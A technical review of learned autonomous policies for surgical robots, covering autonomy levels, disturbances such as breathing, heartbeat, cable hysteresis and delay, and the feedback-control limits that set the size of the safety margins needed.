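# Assuring learned autonomous policies in surgical robotics: disturbances, safety margins and the limits of demonstration data

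## How a surgical robot acts on a learned policy

A surgical robot holds and moves surgical instruments under computer control. The most widely used one, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system, is used for keyhole surgery (laparoscopy), in which instruments and a camera enter the body through narrow tubes (trocars) in small cuts. The surgeon sits at a console, sees inside the body only through the camera, and moves two handles. The robot's arms repeat those movements on a smaller scale at the instrument tips. This is called teleoperation, and it can work over long distances. In October 2026 a surgeon in Florida removed the prostate of a patient 35 miles away, controlling the instruments throughout, according to WSVN's *66-year-old man undergoes groundbreaking remote robotic surgery near Orlando* (2026).

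Research groups are trying to have a policy control the robot in place of the surgeon for parts of an operation. A policy is a rule, here usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next action. A learned policy is trained on recordings of people or through practice in simulation, rather than built from equations an engineer writes, because soft tissue is very hard to describe with equations. But a living body breathes, bleeds and gives way under the instrument, and no collection of recordings contains all the ways it can do so.

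### What today's robots do by themselves

Autonomy is usually rated on a scale from 0 to 5 that Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed in 2017 and that other groups, including Attanasio and colleagues in 2021, adapted to surgery. The scale is based on a division of labour that Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, trace to a technical report on medical electrical equipment. The report lists four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The level of autonomy rises as these functions pass from the surgeon to the machine.

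In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied a version of the scale to the robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They found 49 and placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher.

| Level | What the machine does | Example in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing; there is no robot | Manual laparoscopy |
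| 1, robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's continuous control; may filter tremor or resist some movements | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Runs a preprogrammed action that the surgeon selects and sets up | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet according to a treatment map |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes plans for the individual patient and carries out the one the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
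| 4, high-level autonomy | Picks the best plan, carries it out after approval, and can finish without help | None in Lee and colleagues' count |
| 5, full autonomy | Handles the whole operation without approval or help | None in Lee and colleagues' count |

An autonomy level means little without its definition. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling at level 4, together with laser eye surgery, in which the laser cuts by itself once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye. A January 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, classes most commercial systems as level 0. Even with its definition, a level does not measure danger, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, risk depends on the procedure.

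The autonomy already in clinics is programmed rather than learned, as Gumbs and colleagues note, and it works on targets that hold their shape. Bone does not deform much under a cutter, so once the robot has located the bone, it can calculate where every part of it is. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental implant robot that plans the implants from a scan, follows small movements of the patient's head with an infrared tracker, and drills on its own. This robot can resist a disturbance, meaning an influence that the controller did not command, but the jaw moves as one piece, unlike bowel.

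Machine learning has only a supporting role in FDA-cleared surgical robots. Lee and colleagues found two systems whose FDA documents mention it, Senhance and Cirq. In these systems it helps with tasks such as steering the camera, aligning the robot with the patient's anatomy and taking measurements.

### One command, from camera to tissue

*An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from Dresden with two industrial arms, one for the instrument and one for a stereo camera. Its main task is to grasp a piece of bowel and pull it taut.

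To produce a command, the policy first needs camera images and, usually, readings from the robot's joints. In *ImitateCholec*, Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded both at a typical rate of 30 times a second on the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), an open research version of the da Vinci. Smoke, blood or a nudged camera can corrupt this input before the policy computes anything.

The policy then computes an action. In the Dresden system, the policy runs separately from the robot's control software. A server collects the observations, sends them to the policy, checks each action it returns and forwards only those that pass. A policy whose action is a tool position, or a change in position, is a learned positional controller. It cannot react faster than its images arrive, which at 30 frames a second is every 33 milliseconds. Large networks often need longer than that to compute an action.

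The next layer turns the position target into a motion by planning a smooth path to it from the tool's current position, speed and acceleration. The motion takes half a second by default, or longer if the path would otherwise break limits on acceleration or jerk. If tissue moves during that time, the policy's observation of its position is out of date.

The path then meets a constraint peculiar to keyhole surgery. The instrument's shaft has to pivot about the point where it enters the body, or it will tear at the wound. The da Vinci enforces this with a mechanical linkage; the Dresden arms do it in software, in a loop that runs about 500 times a second, or some sixteen times for every camera frame at 30 Hz. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector from the pivot to the tip and $\mathbf{v}$ the tip velocity that the path calls for, the shaft has to turn at

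$$\boldsymbol{\omega} = \frac{\mathbf{r} \times \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}$$

and the controller works out how the arm outside the body must move to produce that turn. The shaft is a lever. With 10 cm of it inside the patient and 20 cm outside, moving the tip 1 mm to the left means moving the holder 2 mm to the right. Push the instrument in until the proportions are reversed, and a 1 mm error at the holder becomes 2 mm at the tip.

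All of this depends on the controller having the correct location for the pivot. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the shaft stayed within a millimetre of the pivot on a phantom (an artificial model of the anatomy), on tissue outside the body and in live pigs. They computed this distance from the arm's joint readings and the commanded pivot point, so it does not account for the abdominal wall, which can move the real entry point away from the commanded one.

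Poor geometry can make a robot move an instrument inaccurately, as happened in a much cruder set-up. In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot hold ordinary laparoscopic instruments. They measured the instruments' dimensions by hand and located the pivot with a camera. The robot traced straight lines to within about 1.3 mm, but on circles 80 mm across, the radius was off by about 10 mm. They attribute the errors to the hand-measured dimensions and to small errors in locating the pivot, which are magnified because the instrument acts as a lever.

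Finally, the low-level controller, the fast loop that drives the motors, brings each joint to its commanded value. In the dVRK, however, cables run between motor and joint. The cables stretch, the mechanism has play in it, and where a joint settles depends on the direction it came from (hysteresis), so the joint readings can disagree with the true position of the tip. A surgeon at the console watches the tip and corrects for this, and the engineers who designed these drives assumed a human would be in the loop. Without the surgeon, the correction has to come from somewhere else. When the tip touches tissue, the tissue pushes back, slides or stretches, and the next camera image shows the result.

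Delays add up between the surgeon's hand moving and the tool moving. On the humanoid, Liang and colleagues measured a total of about 156 milliseconds, although one cycle of the control loop took only about 24. Tissue drifting at 10 mm a second would travel roughly 1.6 mm during that delay. A policy replacing the surgeon's hand would have most of the same delay, plus its own computing time.

### How a policy learns

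Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. In surgery, a demonstration is a recording of someone teleoperating the robot. The ImitateCholec collection holds more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in total, of the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on 34 pig organs. Each one pairs video from the main camera and from small cameras on the instruments with the position and orientation of every instrument tip. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a function $\hat{a} = f_\theta(o)$ that maps an observation $o$ to an action $\hat{a}$ as close as possible to the one the demonstrator took. This objective measures only how closely the policy matches the demonstrator in recorded situations, not whether a clip lands on the duct. Hansen and colleagues excluded roughly one organ in ten from the collection because the artery branched or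 crossed the duct, so a policy trained only on their data gets no examples of such anatomy. But they did include "recovery" demonstrations, which start from badly placed instruments.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Training takes a great many attempts, and most of the early ones are bad, so it is done in simulation. The difficulty is then that the simulator differs from a real body. According to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, the main remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying the lighting, friction and tissue texture during training so that real conditions amount to one more variation. This helps with whatever differences the designers thought to include. Simulation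 can also target a known defect of the hardware. *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* (2026) pairs a "teacher" that has a perfect model of the robot's geometry with a "student" that has a faulty one, and transfers the resulting policy to a real dVRK.

Most surgical policies in the recent literature are learned by imitation, and a few network designs recur. One is the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a compact network that predicts a short sequence of actions at once instead of a single action. This makes the motion smoother, but when something changes, the robot may be partway through a sequence computed from an old image.

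Diffusion policies deal with a different weakness. Suppose half the demonstrators passed a blood vessel on the left and half on the right. Plain behaviour cloning tends towards the average, which goes through the vessel. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, write one step as

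$$a_{k-1} = \alpha\left(a_k - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(o, a_k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current candidate $a_k$, given the observation $o$; the last term adds a little fresh noise, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the scale of the step. Different starting noise can end at the left-hand path or the right-hand one, and seldom in between. Each step is another pass through the network, so the action takes longer to arrive.

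Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are much larger. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further to output robot actions, so that it can take instructions in words. RT-2 and π0 are general-purpose examples. Surgical researchers have begun to borrow such tools. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) compares several imitation policies at following a surgeon's suture and concludes that this kind of help is a feasible target. A position target from a VLA goes through the same smoothing, pivot geometry and cables as one from a small ACT network.

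### Success, robustness and safety

When a group reports that its policy works, it may mean that the policy succeeded in a test. Rodriguez and colleagues trained a policy by imitation on their bowel task, and it succeeded in 17 of 20 runs. If the runs were independent, this result is consistent with a long-run success rate between about 62 and 97 per cent under the same conditions. It provides little evidence of how the policy would perform under conditions that did not occur in those runs.

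A claim that a policy is robust is hard to check and may be read too broadly unless it names the disturbances tested and their sizes. Empleo and colleagues dropped the needle, moved the camera and moved the phantom while their suturing policy was running in a simulator, and the policy corrected itself. It is fair to call the policy robust to those disturbances, at the sizes they tried, in that simulator. They did not test it with bleeding.

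A policy is safe for a stated clinical use if injuries are rare and mild enough to accept, given the step of the operation, the patients and the supervising surgeon. Safety is a different property from robustness. A policy could place every clip correctly and still scrape an artery on the way, and a test that scores only the clips would miss the injury. A policy that gives up on half its attempts might be quite safe, provided that it gives up by stopping and a surgeon takes over in time. Empleo and colleagues evidently see the difference, since they add to their robust policy a filter on its actions and a monitor that hands control back to the surgeon.

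### Where things stand in late 2026

In ordinary practice, surgeons control the operation, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in September in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes AI in surgery as mainly an aid to clinicians. Researchers test learned autonomy on phantoms, on ex vivo tissue and, in preliminary work, in live pigs. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported success on eight out of eight ex vivo gallbladders. In some of the pig studies, the robot controls the camera while people do the cutting. For example, the system in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) steered the camera through entire kidney removals.

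The operations that drew the most attention this year were teleoperated by surgeons throughout, not autonomous. In July 2026 the University of California San Diego announced that humanoid robots had removed gallbladders from two live animals, in one case with a human assistant and in the other with two robots side by side (UC San Diego, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*). The team had to recalibrate the robots several times during surgery, and the procedures took much longer than on purpose-built systems.

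There is no sign that anyone has yet let a learned policy move an instrument in a patient's tissue. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, found no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on humans. Nordqvist still called the leading results preclinical in September, and a HuffPost Greece article of 1 December, *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* ("Artificial intelligence in the operating room"), describes autonomous surgery as experimental. Robots have acted autonomously on people in imaging. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* lists a fully autonomous thyroid ultrasound scan that researchers tried on human participants with safety staff supervising, but an ultrasound probe stays on the skin.

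## What disturbs a surgical robot during an operation

A robot placing a needle or a clip can usually be off by a millimetre or two. *Efficiently Calibrating Cable-Driven Surgical Robots with RGBD Fiducial Sensing* (Hwang, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020) puts the limit at 2 mm for many of the tasks that researchers have tried to automate, including suturing. Sewing a bypass onto a beating heart requires more accuracy. *Towards Active Tracking of Beating Heart Motion in the Presence of Arrhythmia* (Tuna, Karimov and colleagues, 2014) calls for the instrument to follow the heart's surface with a root-mean-square error (a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight) of 0.1 to 0.25 mm. *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (Lin, Li and Au, 2025) notes that ordinary grasping outside surgery tolerates errors of centimetres, whereas a surgical needle is about 1 mm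 wide.

A factory arm repeats its movements accurately relative to its own base, which is enough if the workpiece stays still. The liver moves during an operation, so even a robot that reaches its commanded position perfectly can miss its target by as far as the liver has moved since the last image.

### Breathing and heartbeat

Under general anaesthetic, a ventilator usually breathes for the patient, and with every breath the diaphragm pushes on the organs below it. In keyhole surgery, surgeons also inflate the abdomen with gas to make room. Wise, Preukschas and colleagues (2023), in *Intraoperative liver deformation and organ motion caused by ventilation, laparotomy, and pneumoperitoneum*, scanned ten live pigs at different points in the breath. Breathing moved the liver by an average of 13.5 mm before inflation, 7.7 mm during inflation and 13.9 mm with the abdomen cut open.

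The gas also displaced the pigs' livers by 14.6 mm on average, and the shift may be much larger in people. *Morphological changes on the human liver during minimally invasive surgery* compares scans taken before and during surgery. It reports that the liver changed in shape and volume and moved an average of 45 mm along the body, with a range of 12 to 78 mm. A plan based on the earlier scan would be off by centimetres before the robot started.

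Breathing is at least slow. If a point travels a distance $A$ and back $f$ times a second along a sine wave, its top speed is

$$v_{\max} = \pi f A$$

For a movement of 7.7 mm and the 12 breaths a minute at which Wise and colleagues ventilated their pigs, that comes to just under 5 mm a second. *Using needle orientation sensing as surrogate signal for respiratory motion estimation* reports measurements consistent with this: vessels in the livers of eight people moved at a mean of 3.5 mm a second along the main axis.

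The motion is hard to summarise in one number, though. In *Quantitative analysis of respiration-induced motion of each liver segment*, the average head-to-foot movement ranged from 3.0 mm in one part of the liver to 8.6 mm in another, so tracking a single point does not give the position of the rest of the liver. The motion varies even more between patients. *Does liver resection/transplantation affect respiratory induced liver motion* cites a study in which liver tumours moved by 6.9 to 35.4 mm.

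The heart's surface travels about as far as the liver but many times faster. In *Robotic-assisted beating heart surgery*, Abuzied and Abayazid (2026) cite a travel of 8.4 mm, one or two beats a second, and peak speeds above 100 mm a second in pigs. Those speeds roughly doubled after an injection of adrenaline. Breathing also shifts the whole heart by up to 25 mm. It changes the size of each beat too, so a model that simply adds the two motions leaves an error. Surgeons can steady part of the surface with a mechanical stabiliser, but 1 to 1.5 mm of motion remains, several times the error that Tuna and colleagues would allow.

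All this assumes a regular heart rhythm. Tuna and colleagues induced atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, in three calves. The heart surface then moved by 7.6 to 20.9 mm, depending on the animal and the spot, and the motion no longer had clear dominant frequencies. They replayed the recordings to a small robot arm, and in some runs gave its controller the true upcoming motion instead of a prediction. The RMS error stayed near 0.3 mm in those runs, but the largest error in one recording was 9.2 mm. A low RMS error can therefore hide a brief error large enough to push a needle through the vessel.

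Breathing and heartbeat move the tissue the robot is operating on. The robot's joint sensors don't register this motion, so the policy can respond only after it appears in an image.

### When the patient or the incision moves

For pelvic surgery, staff tilt the table head-down so that gravity pulls the bowel out of the way, but gravity also pulls the patient down the table. In *Preventing slide in Trendelenburg position* (2013), a trial with 61 patients, the mean slide was 3.0 cm on foam pads and 4.5 cm on gel, a difference that could be due to chance. If the patient slides after the robot is in place, any position the controller has stored relative to the robot's base, such as an incision or the edge of a no-go zone (a region the tool must not enter), becomes wrong by the same distance. A sudden movement is more dangerous. *Robotic Surgery*, a review for anaesthetists, warns that a patient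 who moves while the instruments are docked may suffer torn or punctured organs and vessels.

The incision also moves by itself. The shaft has to pivot about a point called the remote centre of motion, which robots usually keep fixed in space, whether by a linkage or by software. But Fontúrbel, Cisnal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Force-based control strategy for a collaborative robotic camera holder in laparoscopic surgery* that the abdominal wall rises and falls with breathing, other instruments push it about, and its resting position depends on how elastic the patient's abdomen is. They tested their own controller, which pivots the camera to relieve the force on the incision, with a push of 9 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

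This disturbance affects the layer that handles the pivot geometry. If the wall moves and the pivot does not, the shaft presses on the edge of the wound and bends. Su, Schmirander and colleagues (2020) note in *Asymmetric Bimanual Control of Dual-arm Serial Manipulator for Robot-assisted Minimally Invasive Surgeries* that the bending also spoils the correction, because robots generally calculate the tip's position from their joint positions, which do not change when the shaft bends.

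A rough calculation gives the size. Treat the shaft as an elastic rod clamped at the holder, with a length $a$ outside the body and $b$ inside. If the wall pushes it sideways by $\delta$ at the incision, the tip moves by

$$\delta_{\text{tip}} = \delta\left(1 + \frac{3b}{2a}\right)$$

If 20 cm of the shaft is outside the body and 10 cm is inside, the tip moves 1.75 mm when the body wall pushes the shaft 1 mm sideways. The wall is soft and gives way against the shaft, so it moves the shaft less than the wall would have moved without the shaft there.

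### Contact with tissue

When a tool presses on tissue, the tissue pushes back with a force that depends on its stiffness, which varies between organs and with disease. If a policy commands a grasper to a point 2 mm below the surface and the tissue behaves like a spring, the same command presses three times as hard on tissue three times as stiff as that in the training data. A learned positional controller does not control force directly, so the force may do damage even when the position error looks negligible. A threefold difference is reasonable to consider, since Abuzied and Abayazid describe a force controller whose developers tested it over that range. Real tissue is also viscoelastic, so its resistance depends on how fast the tool moves as well as how far.

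The force of contact with tissue also acts on the instrument, bending its slender shaft and changing the tension in its cables, according to *Caveats on the first-generation da Vinci Research Kit* (Cui, Cartucho and colleagues, 2022). The joint sensors cannot detect the bending, so contact disturbs both the tissue and the robot's estimate of where its tip is.

### Why the joints misreport the tip

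That estimate is poor even in free air. Surgical instruments have to be thin, so designers put the motors well away from the tip and run cables to the joints. *Efficient Data-driven Joint-level Calibration of Cable-driven Surgical Robots* (2024) attributes the light, compact arms of the dVRK and of RAVEN-II, another research robot, to this arrangement. The drawback is that the encoders, which measure rotation, sit beside the motors, so the controller estimates the joint angles from their readings with a simple model of the cables.

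Consider a wrist joint that has been bending left and now has to bend right. The motor reverses. At first it only releases the stretch in one cable and takes up the slack in the other, while friction holds the joint where it is. The encoder counts this rotation all the same, so the calculated angle changes and the real one does not. If the motor stops at the same reading after approaching from the opposite side, the wrist comes to rest at a different angle. This is how hysteresis arises. In the notation of Hwang and colleagues,

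$$q_p = f(q_c, \tau)$$

where $q_c$ is the set of joint angles that the robot commands and its encoders report, $\tau$ is the sequence of earlier commands, and $q_p$ is the set of angles at which the joints really are. A correction based on $q_c$ alone cannot remove the error, because the same reading goes with several true positions.

To measure the error, researchers fixed coloured spheres to a dVRK instrument and tracked them with a depth camera. The arm's large joints were almost exact. The tool's three joints were off by about 11, 11 and 21 degrees RMS, and moving one of the last two also moved the other. If a jaw tip is 10 mm beyond the wrist, a 10-degree error at the wrist shifts it by about 1.7 mm. In test movements, the tip missed its target by 2.96 mm on average and 6.20 mm at worst. It came within 2 mm on only 14.1 per cent of pickups, and within 1 mm on 4 per cent. The uncorrected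 robot succeeded in 67 of 170 attempts at moving small blocks between pegs, a standard exercise for trainee surgeons.

Cui and colleagues report a smaller discrepancy, up to 1.02 mm, and consider even that too large for surgery. The figures probably differ because the instruments were different. Cables loosen with wear, and Hwang and colleagues had to fit their correction to one particular arm and instrument. Play between the shaft and the tube it passes through also lets the tool shift without changing the encoder readings.

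A different error comes from the set-up joints, which staff move by hand to position the arm before the operation. On the dVRK their only sensors are potentiometers (variable resistors), and Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, cite errors of up to 5 cm in the calculated position. They recorded a path shaped like an infinity sign and had the robot repeat it. The error was 0.6 mm at first, but 1.9 and 2.8 mm after they had moved the set-up joints. When they stored the path as changes in position instead of absolute positions, it stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 mm. A constant offset $e$ cancels in a difference:

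$$(p_2 + e) - (p_1 + e) = p_2 - p_1$$

A learned ACT policy tied no knots in 20 attempts when it output absolute positions, but tied 18 when it output relative positions. Relative positions cancel hysteresis less completely than they cancel a constant error, because hysteresis changes whenever the joint reverses.

### Delay

Delay moves nothing by itself. It turns the motion of something else into an error of roughly

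$$e \approx v\,t_d$$

where $v$ is the target's speed and $t_d$ the total delay.

A robot that only follows the latest image can stay within 1 mm of a liver moving at 5 mm a second if its delay is no more than 200 milliseconds. The humanoid robot's 156-millisecond delay would be just short enough if nothing else went wrong. The Dresden platform's half-second motions would be too long unless the software replaced each one with an updated motion before it finished.

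For a heart surface moving at 100 mm a second, the limit is 10 milliseconds. Abuzied and Abayazid put the delay of a stereo endoscope at about 12 milliseconds and that of three-dimensional ultrasound at 50 to 100, so imaging alone exceeds that limit before the robot starts to move. The controller therefore has to predict where the surface will be. By one estimate in the same review, a surgeon's hand is slower still, lagging 339 milliseconds behind the mitral valve.

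### Losing sight of the tissue

Smoke from electrosurgery, pooled blood, fogged lenses and glare from wet surfaces can all obscure the camera's view, and an instrument can hide the object it is about to grasp. According to Lin and colleagues, the object being handled takes up only about 1% of the image, so a small patch of blood may cover all of it. While the view is blocked, the error grows as the tissue moves or changes shape. The policy may also misidentify the blood as something else and act on it.

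A nudged camera can be harder to notice because the picture stays sharp. At a working distance of 10 cm, turning the camera by one degree makes everything in view appear to shift by about 1.7 mm. A controller that converts image positions into robot coordinates using the old calibration will be off by that full amount. A policy that compares tool and target within the same image may be less affected, since both shift together.

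### Sorting disturbances by what a controller can do about them

| Disturbance | Size or speed | Where it enters | Course over time | Can the robot measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Liver: about 8 mm, up to 5 mm/s | Tissue and incision | Periodic under a ventilator | Yes, in images or from the ventilator |
| Heartbeat | About 8 mm, over 100 mm/s | Tissue | Nearly periodic, except in arrhythmia | Yes, but late |
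| Patient shift | Centimetres | Stored positions, pivot | Slow slide or sudden jolt | Only by tracking the patient |
| Moving incision | Follows breathing; pushes of several newtons | Pivot geometry | Periodic, with sudden pushes | With a force sensor on the tool holder |
| Contact | Force grows with tissue stiffness | Tissue, shaft and cables | Sudden | Mostly hidden without a force sensor |
| Cables | About 3 mm on average, 6 mm at worst, on one dVRK | Low-level controller, joint readings | Changes with each reversal and with wear | Hidden from encoders; a camera can help |
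| Delay | 12 ms for an image, 156 ms for one whole robot | Every layer | Fairly constant | Yes, by timing |
| Blocked view | May hide the whole target | Policy's input | Sudden | Often |
| Moved camera | 1.7 mm per degree at 10 cm | Policy's input | Sudden, then constant | Not easily |

A controller can prepare for the next cycle of a periodic disturbance, but it can only react to a sudden one or keep its distance beforehand. The distance it needs depends on whether the disturbance is bounded. Breathing under a ventilator is bounded in practice, since the machine sets the rate and volume. Cable error is presumably bounded too, but 6.20 mm is only the largest error that Hwang and colleagues observed, and a worn instrument might exceed it. The effect of a corrupted image has no useful bound, because the network could respond with any position that the robot's other limits allow.

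Measuring a disturbance helps a robot correct for it, and sometimes the measurement can be made before the disturbance arrives. According to Abuzied and Abayazid, an electrocardiogram can reveal an arrhythmia about 90 milliseconds before the heart's motion changes. But the correction can be inaccurate even when the measurement is good. Cordón-Avila, Selim and Abayazid (2025), in *Respiratory Motion Compensation and Haptic Feedback for X-ray-Guided Teleoperated Robotic Needle Insertion*, used a tracker on the outside of a breathing liver phantom to estimate the position of a target inside it. Their estimates were off by less than 3 mm on average, but the needle that the robot steered to follow the target was off by 7.4 mm on one axis.

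### What "unmodelled" means

The table has no column for whether a disturbance was present in training, because the answer depends on the controller and not on the body. Engineers often write the motion of a system as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + d_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the command, $f$ the model, and $d_t$ everything that the model leaves out. Put breathing into $f$ and it drops out of $d_t$, although the patient is breathing exactly as before. A disturbance is unmodelled only relative to a particular set of equations and a particular set of training data.

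For example, in their experiment with the pegs, Hwang and colleagues trained one correction network on random movements of the robot and another on movements like those in the task. The robot succeeded in 69 per cent of transfers with the first network and 97 per cent with the second. The robot and the type of network were the same, so the difference came from which part of the cables' behaviour the training data covered.

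Developers can also deliberately add a disturbance to the training data. *Improving the realism of robotic surgery simulation* (2024) describes networks that learn the dVRK's positioning errors and then inject similar errors into a simulator. The argument for doing this instead of correcting the real robot is that injected errors only need to resemble the real ones statistically, whereas a correction has to be right at every moment.

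*Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* uses a cruder method, domain randomisation. In each simulated run, every joint gets a random constant error of up to 0.05 radians (just under 3 degrees), and the camera starts up to 2 cm and 10 degrees away from its usual pose. Real cable errors depend on past motion and are linked across joints, as the paper acknowledges. Whether the random errors cover the real ones depends on the robot. The wrist joints that Hwang and colleagues measured were off by several times the 0.05-radian limit.

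Demonstrations have the same limits. A recording contains the slack of the instrument used that day and the surgeon's corrections for it. After the instrument is replaced, part of the error is unmodelled again. Even a regular motion is unmodelled if the recordings lack it. For example, a ventilator moves tissue about as predictably as any disturbance could, but a policy trained only on tissue outside the body has no data on that motion.

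## How controllers hold position when the model is wrong

A controller can oppose a disturbance that nobody has modelled, as long as it can measure the resulting error. This is called feedback, and every surgical robot depends on it, with or without a learned policy. Feedback removes less of the error when the disturbance changes quickly or the measurement arrives late.

### A tool that follows moving tissue

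Suppose a tool at position $x$ has to stay over a spot of tissue at position $r$, and the controller moves the tool at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

$$\dot{x} = k\,(r - x)$$

The number $k$ is the gain. With $k = 10$ per second, a gap of 1 mm makes the tool move at 10 mm a second. The equation contains no model of breathing or of the heart. But the tool moves only while there is a gap, so it always trails behind moving tissue. If the tissue swings as a sine wave by a distance $A$ to either side of its midpoint, at $\omega$ radians per second, the gap swings by

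$$\frac{A\,\omega}{\sqrt{\omega^2 + k^2}}$$

With $k = 10$, a breathing motion of 10 mm at 0.25 Hz leaves an error of about 1.6 mm, and a heartbeat motion of 3 mm at 1.2 Hz leaves about 1.8 mm. The smaller motion causes the larger error because the controller removes 84 per cent of the breathing motion but only 40 per cent of the heartbeat motion.

When the tissue moves slowly, the formula reduces to the tissue's top speed divided by $k$. The tool then follows the tissue with a lag of about $1/k$ seconds.

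Vossel, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *MINARO HD*, measured such a lag on a 2.5 kg handheld robot that mills bone for partial knee replacements. A camera tracks the bone and the cutting tool every 3 milliseconds, and three motors shift the tool to cancel movements of the surgeon's hand or the patient's leg. The error grew by 0.025 mm for every millimetre per second of target speed, which is a lag of 25 milliseconds, or a $k$ of about 40. It stayed within 0.5 mm up to 18 mm a second, more than three times the top speed of a breathing liver. If the trend held, the error would be about 2.5 mm on a heart surface moving at 100 mm a second. For these tests the team clamped the robot to a table and added the target's motion in software, so no hand or bone moved.

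Vossel and colleagues also conclude that the robot can compensate for movements of up to 12 Hz, which would cover hand tremor (8 to 12 Hz). They calculated that figure from the time the robot took to complete a 2 mm step, not from how well it followed a trembling target. A simple follower with $k = 40$ would leave 78 per cent of an 8 Hz tremor in place. The robot can probably move at the frequency of tremor, but it may not remove most of it.

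### Why the gain cannot simply go up

Raising $k$ to 100 would, on paper, cut both errors in the worked example to about 0.2 mm. In a real robot, however, the controller receives the gap late. With a delay of $t_d$ the equation becomes

$$\dot{x}(t) = k\,\big[r(t - t_d) - x(t - t_d)\big]$$

When the tool reaches the tissue, the controller is still receiving the gap from a moment ago, so it keeps the tool moving and overshoots. The correction for the overshoot is late as well. The swings die out only if

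$$k\,t_d < \frac{\pi}{2}$$

and otherwise they persist or grow until something stops them.

With the 156-millisecond delay that Liang and colleagues measured on their humanoid robot, the limit is $k = 10.07$, so the modest gain of 10 is within one per cent of instability. Engineers describe this distance with two numbers. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before the swings stopped dying out, here 1.01. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, expressed as an angle where a full cycle is 360 degrees, and here it is less than one degree.

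A common design target for phase margin is 45 to 60 degrees. With this delay, reaching 60 degrees requires lowering the gain $k$ to about 3.4, which raises the breathing error to 4.7 mm and the heartbeat error to 4.9 mm. The heart itself swings by only 3 mm, so keeping the tool still would give a smaller heartbeat error. Tracking makes this error worse because the heart is often moving the other way by the time the correction arrives.

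Huang, Bohley and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Respiratory Sensing and Gated Control for Autonomous Needle Insertion*, designed their needle robot to have a minimum phase margin. They added a lead compensator, which corrects earlier because it responds to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size, but also amplifies sensor noise. They searched for settings that met the minimum phase margin and kept the noise within a limit, then chose the one with the least lag.

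A learned positional controller that works from camera images closes the same kind of loop. Its gain is how much its output changes when the gap in the image changes. This gain results from training rather than being set by anyone, and it may differ from one image to the next, so the loop's margins are unknown unless someone measures them.

Feedback also corrects only the error it measures. If a cable has stretched and the joint reading is wrong by 2 mm, the controller will bring the reading to the target and leave the tool 2 mm away. A camera can correct for errors in the joints within its view, but Joglekar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Tracking-in-the-Loop Control of Cable-Driven Surgical Manipulators under Erroneous Kinematic Chains*, point out that it cannot see errors in the joints outside the body. They designed a controller for those joints, proved it stable despite the wrong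 readings, and tested it in simulation and on real equipment. If the target $r$ comes from a policy, feedback moves the tool there even if the target is wrong.

### Estimating the disturbance and cancelling it

Plain feedback corrects the tool's position only after the tool has been displaced. A disturbance observer estimates the force displacing it, so that the motors can push back with equal force. Li (2024), in *Developing a Two-Arm Robot-Assisted System for Arthroscopic Surgery*, built one for a robot that holds an arthroscope, the camera that surgeons use inside joints.

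The starting point is the equation of motion of a robot arm:

$$M\ddot{q} + S\dot{q} + g = u + d$$

Here $q$ is the set of joint angles, $M$ the arm's inertia, $S$ the forces that depend on speed, $g$ gravity and $u$ the motor torque. Everything else goes into $d$, including friction, the weight of an attached tool, a push from outside and mistakes in $M$, $S$ and $g$. In principle $d$ is what remains when the other terms are known. The difficulty is the acceleration $\ddot{q}$, since robots seldom measure it and calculating it from the joint angles amplifies noise. Li avoids this by splitting the estimate $\hat{d}$ into two parts, one proportional to joint speed and one that the controller updates in each cycle. Together they obey

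$$\dot{\hat{d}} = L\,(d - \hat{d})$$

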